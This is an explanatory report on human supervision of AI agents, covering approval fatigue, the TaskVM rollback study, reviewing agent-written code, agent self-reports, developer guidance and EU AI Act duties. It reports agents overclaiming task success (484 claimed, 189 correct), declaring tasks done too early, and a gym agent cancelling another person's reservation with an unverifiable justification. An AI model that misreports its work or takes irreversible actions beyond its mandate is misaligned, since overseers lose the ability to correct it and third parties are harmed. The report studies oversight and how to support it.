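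The number of approval requests matters because of approval fatigue, the tendency to approve requests without reading them after seeing many harmless ones. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI for *Looks Fine to Me* and heard people describe approving commands they had not examined. One participant said that a long exchange with an agent could consist mostly of "yes", "no" and "fix this". A supervisor who approves commands this way still has actual control over each action but does not use it.

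Approving everything and approving only risky actions can fail in different ways. The chance that an approval step stops a harmful action is roughly

$$P_{\text{stop}} = P_{\text{ask}} \times P_{\text{read}} \times P_{\text{recognise}}$$

where $P_{\text{ask}}$ is the chance that the agent asks about the harmful action, $P_{\text{read}}$ the chance that the supervisor reads the request, and $P_{\text{recognise}}$ the chance that she sees the problem and refuses. Suppose an agent asks about all 100 of its actions, and the supervisor reads one request in five and recognises 80 per cent of the problems she reads about. The approval step then stops 1 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 16 per cent of harmful actions.

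If the agent asks about only the ten actions that seem risky, she might read 90 per cent of the requests. If it also picks out 70 per cent of the harmful actions, about as well as Morae picked out the moments for a pause, the result is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 50 per cent. With these invented numbers, asking less often works better as long as the agent picks out at least 22 per cent of the harmful actions. But the agent won't ask about the harmful actions it misses, so the supervisor also needs some way to see what it did without asking.

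Anthropic's 2026 data on the use of its agents suggest that experienced users move, on their own, from approving individual actions to letting the agent work and intervening when needed. They may have learned which moments deserve attention, or they may be tired of approving actions. Usage data can't distinguish the two unless they also show whether people intervened when the agent was wrong.

Intervening also works only for mistakes that take time. A user who watches an agent fill a shopping basket with the wrong products has a minute to stop it. The gym agent cancelled a reservation through a request to the booking software, which probably took less than a second, so even an attentive user could not have stepped in. An agent has to ask before it takes a single, quick action that would harm somebody else.

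### Being able to stop and go back

People can keep control over a delegated task in ways other than approval. The Indian Express reports that a guide to adopting AI agents, by the marketing professor Stefano Puntoni and the AI researcher Thomas McKinlay, lists editing, pausing, stopping and reversing what the agent does. In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) built a system called TaskVM around these functions and tested whether it made people feel more in control.

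TaskVM describes a task by the state in which the user wants to find her applications afterwards. Suppose she postpones a briefing by a day. The calendar entry and the announcement to her team must change, but a flight she has already paid for must stay as it is. The interface shows the values she wants, the ones the agent must leave alone and the ones that currently appear on the screen. The task counts as done only if

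$$(S_{\text{observed}} \models S_{\text{desired}}) \land (S_{\text{observed}} \models S_{\text{preserve}})$$

which means that the observed state satisfies both the desired changes and the protected values. A second run of the language model checks this from new screenshots, so the agent's own claim to have finished is not enough.

TaskVM also sorts actions by how far the user can undo them. She can fully reverse some, such as ticking a box in a form she has not submitted. She can only compensate for others with a further action, such as sending a correction to an earlier message. Some, such as a completed payment, are irreversible. When she asks to return to an earlier point, TaskVM first shows which steps it can restore and which effects will remain.

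In the experiment, 37 people supervised an agent using two interfaces, TaskVM and an ordinary chat window beside a live picture of the screen. The agent's work was recorded on simulated applications, so it took the same steps and made the same errors at the same moments with both. After using each interface, participants rated four aspects of control, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a score for recovery control.

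| Average rating (1 to 7) | TaskVM | Chat | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery control | 5.56 | 4.63 | .005 |
| – stopping and redirecting the agent | 5.68 | 4.43 | .0035 |
| – correcting errors | 5.49 | 4.59 | .016 |
| – overall control | 5.35 | 4.35 | .0099 |
| – influence on the agent | 5.73 | 5.14 | .0475 |
| Trust | 5.54 | 4.36 | .003 |

The agent did the same things in both conditions, so its capability cannot explain the stronger sense of control. A likely cause is the means to stop the agent and recover. The largest difference was in stopping and redirecting the agent. Eleven people used TaskVM's rollback function a total of 17 times, mostly in tasks that did not call for it, while two people went back four times with the chat window.

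But TaskVM was also the only interface that listed the desired, protected and observed values, and seeing these might have made participants feel more in control even without a rollback button. Ratings of the agent's predictability did not differ significantly (5.07 against 4.50, p = .08), which gives this explanation little support but does not rule it out. A third group with TaskVM's display but no recovery functions would show whether the display alone increases the sense of control.

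### Did TaskVM give people more actual control?

In some tasks, participants had to step in at a scripted point, for example to change a date without disturbing other records. With each interface, 18 of 35 scored attempts had succeeded by the end of the task. One possible interpretation is that people felt more in control with TaskVM but were no better at intervening.

The individual results make that conclusion doubtful. Eighteen people succeeded only with TaskVM, 18 only with the chat window, one with neither and nobody with both. If success with one interface were unrelated to success with the other, about nine people should have succeeded with both. Yang and colleagues attribute the split to how individuals intervened, but differences in skill would make some people succeed twice and others fail twice. Nineteen participants had started with TaskVM and 18 with the chat window, so the order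 of the conditions, or the tasks paired with each order, may have determined who succeeded. If so, the equal totals are weak evidence about whether TaskVM helps.

The recording also limited what participants could change. When someone did something the script did not cover, an operator steered the session back to the script.

An automated test without human participants gives better evidence on actual control. TaskVM restored the earlier state in 4 of the 6 trials that required it. Two other agents, which had no undo function, never did so (in 3 trials for one and 5 for the other). TaskVM's undo is a real gain, but a user who relies on it may feel more in control than she is, because it failed in a third of the trials. TaskVM was also slow. It took more than twice as long over the 36 test tasks as the simpler agent that came closest to it, which got 18 tasks fully correct to TaskVM's 21.

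Sometimes nobody knows in advance whether an action is reversible. A person can normally rejoin a waiting list, so the gym agent might have classed the cancellation as something it could compensate for. It didn't find out that it couldn't add the member back until the user asked it to. An agent that can't be sure should treat an action as irreversible and ask first, particularly when the action affects someone who has not delegated anything to the agent.

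### Satisfied users who feel less in control

People can like what an AI system produces without feeling that they direct it. In Pyae's survey, satisfaction averaged 4.22 out of 5 and perceived control 3.33, a gap of 0.72 standard deviations. The two were only moderately related (r = 0.32), so differences in satisfaction accounted for about 10 per cent of the differences in perceived control. A company that measures only satisfaction could therefore miss a weak sense of control.

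The size of the gap deserves less weight because the two averages come from different questions. Whatever their experience, people may agree more readily that a chatbot helps with their tasks than that they are in control of it. The survey also measured perceived control with a single question, most respondents were students, and it covered chatbots, which mostly answer questions rather than take actions as agents do.

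In the same survey, people who felt comfortable telling a chatbot that it was wrong reported more control (r = 0.30), as did, to a lesser extent, those who often asked it to improve an answer (r = 0.22). People who double-checked its information did not report significantly more control (r = 0.06). These correlations don't show what causes what, and people who already feel in control may be more willing to correct a chatbot. But they fit the TaskVM result, in which people felt more in control when they had better ways to change what the agent did.

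It is still unclear whether people need such features to feel in control of an agent. Puntoni speculates that people may come to see agents as extensions of themselves and feel in control of even very independent ones, but he told The Indian Express that he was not sure how likely this was.

### Reviewing code that looks finished

Coding agents give supervisors an unusual amount of actual control after the work is done, because a programmer can read every line of the code, test it and change it before anyone uses the program. To study how well people use this control, Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people who knew at least basic Python complete six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, had a hidden defect in another and had a visible defect in the third.

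Participants had to run automatic checks before handing in the code. Code with a visible defect failed these checks, and a comment pointed out the problem, but code with a hidden defect passed. In one task, for example, the program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's total charges, but it ignored the refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have revealed the defect, because the balance would not have been zero. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

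Participants fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects. Almost all of them did more than run the required checks, but their efforts broke down at different points:

| Stage reached | Hidden defects (of 71) |
|---|---|
| The participant did some additional checking | 65 |
| The checking concerned a specific requirement of the task | 40 |
| It produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 |
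| The participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more in other ways, such as by reading the code directly. The largest loss came between the first two stages, when people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its work without saying what to look for. In five cases, participants had the evidence but did not recognise what it meant.

In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants left a hidden defect in the code, they still rated their confidence that it met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. The study did not measure sense of control, which is different from confidence in a result. But confidence affects how people use the control they have, because a programmer who is sure that the code works has no reason to change it.

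Programming experience helped. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17 per cent, although the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents was not associated with fixing more defects. Being used to delegating may therefore not make up for a lack of knowledge of the work, which is a reason for caution about experienced users who approve less and intervene more.

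### How long does a visible failure keep people alert?

After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had done. In the second round, they fixed 51 per cent of the hidden defects, up from 28 per cent. They were no more likely than before to do additional checks, but they recognised more defects. One said that failing a task they had thought correct suggested "there might be a trap". Here, information given after one task improved supervision of the next, though practice may also have helped. Outside a laboratory, there may be nobody to reveal the mistakes.

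The effect of a visible failure within a round is less certain. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came immediately after one with a visible defect, and 1 of 11 when there was a correct task in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure makes people more vigilant and that this fades after a single success.

However, fading alone can't explain these numbers. Participants who met the hidden defect before the visible one fixed it in 39 per cent of cases. If an effect of the failure had merely worn off, the rate should have returned to about that level, but it was only 9 per cent (1 of 11). The 11 tasks came from just six people, who may have been weaker programmers. The tasks also varied greatly in difficulty, and although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this, they call the evidence suggestive. Overall, participants did no better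 after a visible failure than before one (40 per cent against 39).

Relying on occasional errors to keep supervisors alert is therefore unwise. A system could instead state what its checks have covered. In the billing task, the message "no test included a refund" would have shown the participant the gap before they handed in the code.

### Can a supervisor believe the agent's report?

In most experiments on cars and robots, the explanations were true because the researchers had written them, but an AI agent writes its own, and they can be wrong. In the week-long study that preceded Morae, the agent reported that it had completed 484 tasks, but Peng and colleagues judged only 189 of them (39 per cent) correctly completed. In 113 cases, the agent had plainly failed, for example by adding a product as the cheapest without having sorted the list. In the other 182, it had filled a gap in the request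 or chosen among several options without asking. In such cases, a report that it had bought the cheapest water could be literally true and still leave out what the user needed to know.

That agent ran on an older language model, GPT-4 by default, but the problem persists with newer models. All the agents in the automated TaskVM test used GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model. Yang and colleagues found that the two comparison agents often failed because they declared a task complete too early. One of them stopped before a web page had saved its changes.

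A supervisor can check what an agent did more easily than why it did it. Many language models write out a reasoning trace, in which they work through a problem before they act or answer. These traces can expose a mistaken assumption or a bad plan, so they are worth reading. But experiments have repeatedly found that a trace can leave out something that influenced the answer, so a plausible trace does not prove that the model acted for the reasons it gives. The gym agent wrote that it had cancelled the reservation to test the booking software. The gym's records would show the cancellation, but the user could not verify that testing was the reason for it.

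The harm a false report does depends on when the agent gives it. If the agent misdescribes an action in an approval request, the supervisor may allow something she would have refused. If it misreports an action afterward, she may not discover the mistake while she can still correct it, for instance by cancelling a wrong booking on the same day. In both cases, she may feel strongly in control because she believes she is well informed.

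### Summaries, logs and lists of changes

The software around an agent can record the agent's actions, or compare the state of the world before and after them, so a supervisor does not have to rely on the agent's description.

| Form | What it contains | What the supervisor may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | the agent's own account of the task | false claims of success and side effects that the agent leaves out |
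| Action log | each click, command or request that the software recorded | whether an action had its intended effect, or one bad line among hundreds |
| List of changes | differences between the state before and after | changes in places that nobody compared, and things that should have changed but didn't |

Suppose the trip agent moves a hotel booking by a day and, in the process, deletes the traveller's request for a quiet room. Its summary might read "Your hotel is now booked for Thursday", which is true but omits the deletion. The log would contain every click on the hotel's website, including the one that cleared the request, but the traveller would have to know what to look for. A list of changes would have two lines, the new date and the deleted request, and she could read it in seconds.

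The in-car assistant's step-by-step reports and Morae's sounds kept people informed during the task. A list of changes is better for checking the outcome, because it leaves out everything the agent tried along the way. Programmers already have such a list for code, called a diff, which marks the lines an edit added or removed.

A list of changes can also leave problems unnoticed. Participants in the coding study could inspect all the code the agent had produced, but they still left 43 of the 71 hidden defects in it. A step the agent left out, such as subtracting refunds, is easy to overlook because there is no line to notice. A list that covered only the gym user's own bookings would have shown that he moved from fourth place to third, but not that someone else lost a place.

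A screen also cannot show everything. Yang and colleagues give the example of a booking page that displays a new date, which does not prove that the airline has processed a refund. Their independent check uses the same language model as the agent, so both may make the same mistake.

The TaskVM study suggests that people can overestimate what they know even with a good display. During some of the tasks, participants answered three questions about the state of the applications and rated their confidence. They were about 70 per cent confident with both interfaces, but got all three answers right in 57 per cent of cases with TaskVM and 45 per cent with the chat window. The comparison rests on about 20 answers for each interface, so it is not reliable evidence that TaskVM improves understanding.

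An agent can also list its changes before it acts. A coding agent can present its edits as a proposal, and a booking agent could show which records it is about to alter and wait for approval. In the gym case, the list would have included "cancel another member's place", and the user could have refused before that member lost the place. This works only if the agent can foresee its effects and the software then prevents it from doing anything not on the list.

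## What developers and EU law require before, during and after a task

OpenAI asks its agents to agree on limits with the user before they start a long task. This rule is in the 27 October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, which calls these limits a "scope of autonomy" (OpenAI, 2025). They cover what the agent may try to do, what it may spend or change, and when it must stop and ask. In one example, a user wants an agent to book a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the agent proposes non-stop flights, three nights near Canary Wharf, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, and asks whether to go ahead.

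The user gets one approval request before the task instead of one before each booking. OpenAI cites the risk of approval fatigue but offers no data to support its choice. The agent must ask again before exceeding the limits, even if the extra step seems to be in the user's interest. OpenAI also suggests recording the limits in a form that software can check. A payment system could then refuse to pay $4,200, whatever the agent had inferred about the user's wishes.

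A second rule covers side effects, such as spending money, sending emails or deleting files. The agent should prefer steps that are easy to reverse. It should consider backing up the data or doing a dry run (a rehearsal that changes nothing) before taking an irreversible step. It should also record what it did and how to reverse it.

### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI released a new version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as a reorganisation around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. The new version keeps the London trip example, with the same budget and deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*. In another example Clubic describes, a user tells the agent to get a $150 ticket change fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for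 bereaved travellers. The agent may not invent a death in the family, and it must admit that it failed before asking whether the user will pay.

One of the two changes to OpenAI's Model Spec that matter for supervisors is a new section on human oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, summarises it as requiring models to support correction and shutdown, make their actions easy to follow, and report any sign that someone has compromised the oversight.

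OpenAI also moved the rule on side effects from "root" level to "user" level. Nobody can override a root-level rule by instruction, but a user can explicitly override a user-level one, so a user could presumably now tell an agent to stop warning them about side effects. Mowshowitz regrets the move, but reports an assessment by Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that it makes no practical difference because of what users could already do. In the changelog, OpenAI also promises clearer guidance on authorisation, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026).

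Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what the model should do in difficult cases. It is easy to see that an agent shouldn't invent a bereavement, but harder for an agent to judge whether anyone in an office will miss a three-year-old spreadsheet.

According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI also says that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests for how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec. Such tests could show whether an agent asks before it deletes something, but not whether the user reads the question.

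### Why OpenAI's advice on progress messages keeps changing

The Model Spec says more about when an agent should ask than about how often it should report. OpenAI's prompting guides, which recommend instructions for each new model, advise developers on how often agents should report. This advice has changed several times since August 2025.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide*, from that month, describes a model trained to present a plan before the task and send regular updates during it. In these "preambles", the agent tells the user what it is about to do with its tools and why. OpenAI expected them to create a "much better interactive user experience", especially in long tasks.

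On 23 September 2025, OpenAI (2025) told developers to remove any request for preambles when using GPT-5-Codex, a programming model, because such requests made it stop before finishing the task. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* later extended this advice to plans and other status updates. From GPT-5.3-Codex on, software can address this problem by labelling a message as "commentary" or "final_answer", so the model can distinguish an update from the end of the task. *The Official Codex Prompting Guide* (2026), a blog post, explains these labels and describes a to-do list that a program can show to the user, with each item marked pending, in progress or completed.

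Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has separate public instructions for different models. The GPT-5.1 instructions, which TechDevNotes reproduces, describe an agent that makes and updates plans and can request approval for commands. According to Mintlify's summary of Codex's instructions, a preamble should be one or two sentences long, or 8 to 12 words for a quick update. At the end of a task, the agent should describe small changes in a few bullet points and add a general description for complex ones.

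OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommended a short message before long tasks because users notice how long they wait for the first visible response. The current guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, concentrates on the end of the task. The interface collapses the progress messages once the final answer appears, so the answer has to make sense to someone who has read none of them. Such an answer helps a supervisor who has been away from her desk, but she may never see a warning that appeared only in a progress message.

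None of these reasons is about the supervisor's control. The experiment with the in-car assistant supports the reason about waiting, since step reports made the same wait seem shorter. But OpenAI's guides offer no evidence that their timing helps anyone notice or stop a mistake. OpenAI says in the *Codex Prompting Guide* that it tuned its recommended instructions on internal tests. The goals it lists include correctness, completeness, tool use and "bias for action", but not a user's ability to follow the work.

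### When the agent should stop

*Using GPT-6.2* gives developers optional sample instructions under which the agent stops only when the task has changed significantly, the agent is blocked, the user has to make a decision, or the next action is irreversible or destructive. If a detail is unclear, the agent should make a reasonable, reversible assumption, state it and carry on. With an additional tool, it can also ask a question and meanwhile do work that doesn't depend on the answer.

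Codex also has approval requests that the software enforces regardless of the model's judgment. According to OpenAI, Codex in its automatic mode edits files and runs commands in its working folder without asking. It asks before it edits files elsewhere or runs a command that needs the network, and it always asks before using a connected tool whose maker has labelled the action destructive. These requests therefore depend on which folder is the working folder and how the tool's maker has labelled the action. If a user makes a shared folder the working folder, the software may let Codex delete files there without asking.

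Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on the model's judgment than on detailed rules. On long tasks, Claude should avoid holding up the work while it waits for a person. It can keep working while it finds a way to ask someone, or make its choices clear and reversible. But it should take special care with destructive actions, since a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before one. Anthropic's reason is that mistakes can spread further when an agent works alone. Like OpenAI, Anthropic argues for this timing but offers no experimental evidence.

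The constitution describes how Claude should behave, which may differ from how it does. In its February 2026 prompting guide for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic warned that the model might delete files or take other steps that are hard to reverse unless developers told it to confirm first. Anthropic also noted that recent models might skip the summary after using tools, and suggested an instruction for developers who wanted a summary. It has since released several models, and this behavior can change with each one.

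### Cleaning up a shared folder

In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI gives "clean up my desktop" as an example of a request that an agent could misunderstand by deleting every file. Suppose a team leader asks an agent to clean up a folder she shares with eleven colleagues. The agent first looks through the folder without changing anything. It finds 310 exact duplicates and 140 files that nobody has opened since 2023. An agent that followed the rules above might then write these messages (the messages and numbers are invented):

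| When | Message |
|---|---|
| Before the whole task | "I suggest moving 131 old files to an archive, where anyone can restore them, and leaving nine signed contracts where they are. I would also delete 310 duplicates, but I'll ask you again first. Here is the full list. Shall I start?" |
| During the task | "The current budget uses one of the old files, rates.xlsx, so I'm leaving it in place." |
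| Before the deletion | "I have moved 130 files. Next I would permanently delete the 310 duplicates. An identical copy of each one will remain. Delete them?" |
| After the whole task | "I deleted 310 duplicates and moved 130 old files to the archive. I left the nine contracts and rates.xlsx, which the budget uses. To restore an archived file, move it back or ask me." |

The first message gives the team leader the most actual control, because she can still change any part of the plan. The third makes her decide at the last moment when she can still save the duplicates. If she had already seen the list and approved their deletion, asking her again might be one of the needless confirmations that OpenAI wants to avoid. The last message repeats the point about rates.xlsx because she may have missed the progress message.

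OpenAI's documents differ on whether the agent needs to send the first message. In the 2025 Model Spec, a user asks for a similar clean-up of his email. The Spec recommends that the agent show him the newsletters before unsubscribing, archive old promotions instead of deleting them, and ask whether he agrees. The agent therefore asks even about archiving, which is reversible. Under the sample instruction for GPT-6.2, it could archive the old files at once, state its assumptions, and stop only before the deletion.

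In a private mailbox this makes little difference. In a shared folder, a colleague may look for a file five minutes before a meeting and not know that an agent has moved it. The team leader, who got the messages, can reverse the move, but the colleague first has to find out what happened. The 2025 Spec asks agents to limit disruption to "non-users". It would help if the agent left a note in the folder, or asked the team leader to warn the others before it started.

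### Three duties in the EU AI Act

The developers' rules mostly concern what an agent tells its user. The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, also gives rights to people who never chose to use the system. Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system or puts it on the market, and a deployer uses it at work. For example, an employer who buys software to rank job applicants is a deployer.

Three articles deal with explanations or the information a supervisor needs:

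| | Article 13 | Article 14 | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | before the deployer uses the system | while the system is in use | after a decision |
| Who receives it | the deployer | the people who oversee the system | the person affected by the decision |
| Who owes it | the provider | the provider, through the design; the deployer must appoint competent people | the deployer |
| What they receive | instructions on the system's purpose, accuracy, limits, known risks and oversight measures | the means to monitor, interpret, override and stop the system | an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |

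All three apply only to "high-risk" systems, and Article 86 covers only most of the systems in Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control. An agent that tidies a folder is not normally high-risk, but it could become so if it also sorted the job applications it found there. The gym member who lost a place on the waiting list would have no right to an explanation under Article 86, because booking classes is not in Annex III. Cars, ships and aircraft are largely outside Articles 13 and 14 because the EU regulates them through separate safety laws.

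Article 13 covers information given before a system is put to use, not before each decision. A provider might warn an employer in January that its software is less accurate for people with career gaps. In June, a recruiter who sees a low score still needs to know whether a gap caused it. The instructions should help her interpret the score, but she may have read them months ago or not at all.

Article 14 is the closest of the three to a supervisor's needs. The person who oversees the system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Like the main definitions of meaningful human control, it covers what people can do, not whether they feel in control.

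However, Article 14 sets no general rule for how early overseers must receive information. If the software sends rejections at midnight, a recruiter who reads the scores at nine the next morning can only reverse decisions that the applicants already know about. According to the law's recitals, which explain its purpose, overseers should be able to decide whether, when and how to intervene. This implies that they need information early enough to act on it, but the provider has to work out how early that is. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for the police and border authorities.

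### Explaining a decision to the person it affects

Article 86 lets a person ask for an explanation if a decision has legal or similarly serious effects on her and she believes it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the recitals, the explanation should give her a basis for exercising her rights, which includes contesting the decision. The explanation has to come after the decision, because there is nothing to contest earlier. The article sets no deadline, though, and a delay can make the explanation much less useful. For example, if an employer keeps a job open for two weeks, an applicant who learns on the third day that the software misread a date still has time to ask for a correction.

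Two people can therefore need the same facts at different times. Before rejecting the applicant, the recruiter needs to know that a career gap lowered her score and that the software handles gaps badly. The applicant needs to know afterwards that software ranked her, that the gap counted against her, and that a recruiter made the final decision. An employer can explain the decision well to the applicant without showing that the recruiter could have prevented the rejection.

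The Act states the purpose of each duty but cites no experiments on timing. Article 86's purpose is enough to justify explaining afterwards. Experiments would be useful for Article 14, because whether a recruiter can oversee 200 rankings an hour depends on how people behave.

### Which dates apply

Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the systems in Annex III. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

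Article 86 appears to have kept its original date of 2 August 2026. The Commission's November 2025 Omnibus proposal postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, which include Articles 13 and 14. Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Readers can check the date in the final wording of Article 113.

Even with that date, the right may be hard to use before December 2027. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part of Chapter III, so an employer could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which includes recruitment software. If the decision is fully automated, she may not need this argument, because EU data protection law already entitles her to meaningful information about the logic involved.

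If the applicant is right, the duty to explain decisions afterwards applies 16 months before the duty to make systems open to oversight during use. An employer might then have to explain a score to her before the provider has to supply the information needed to interpret it.
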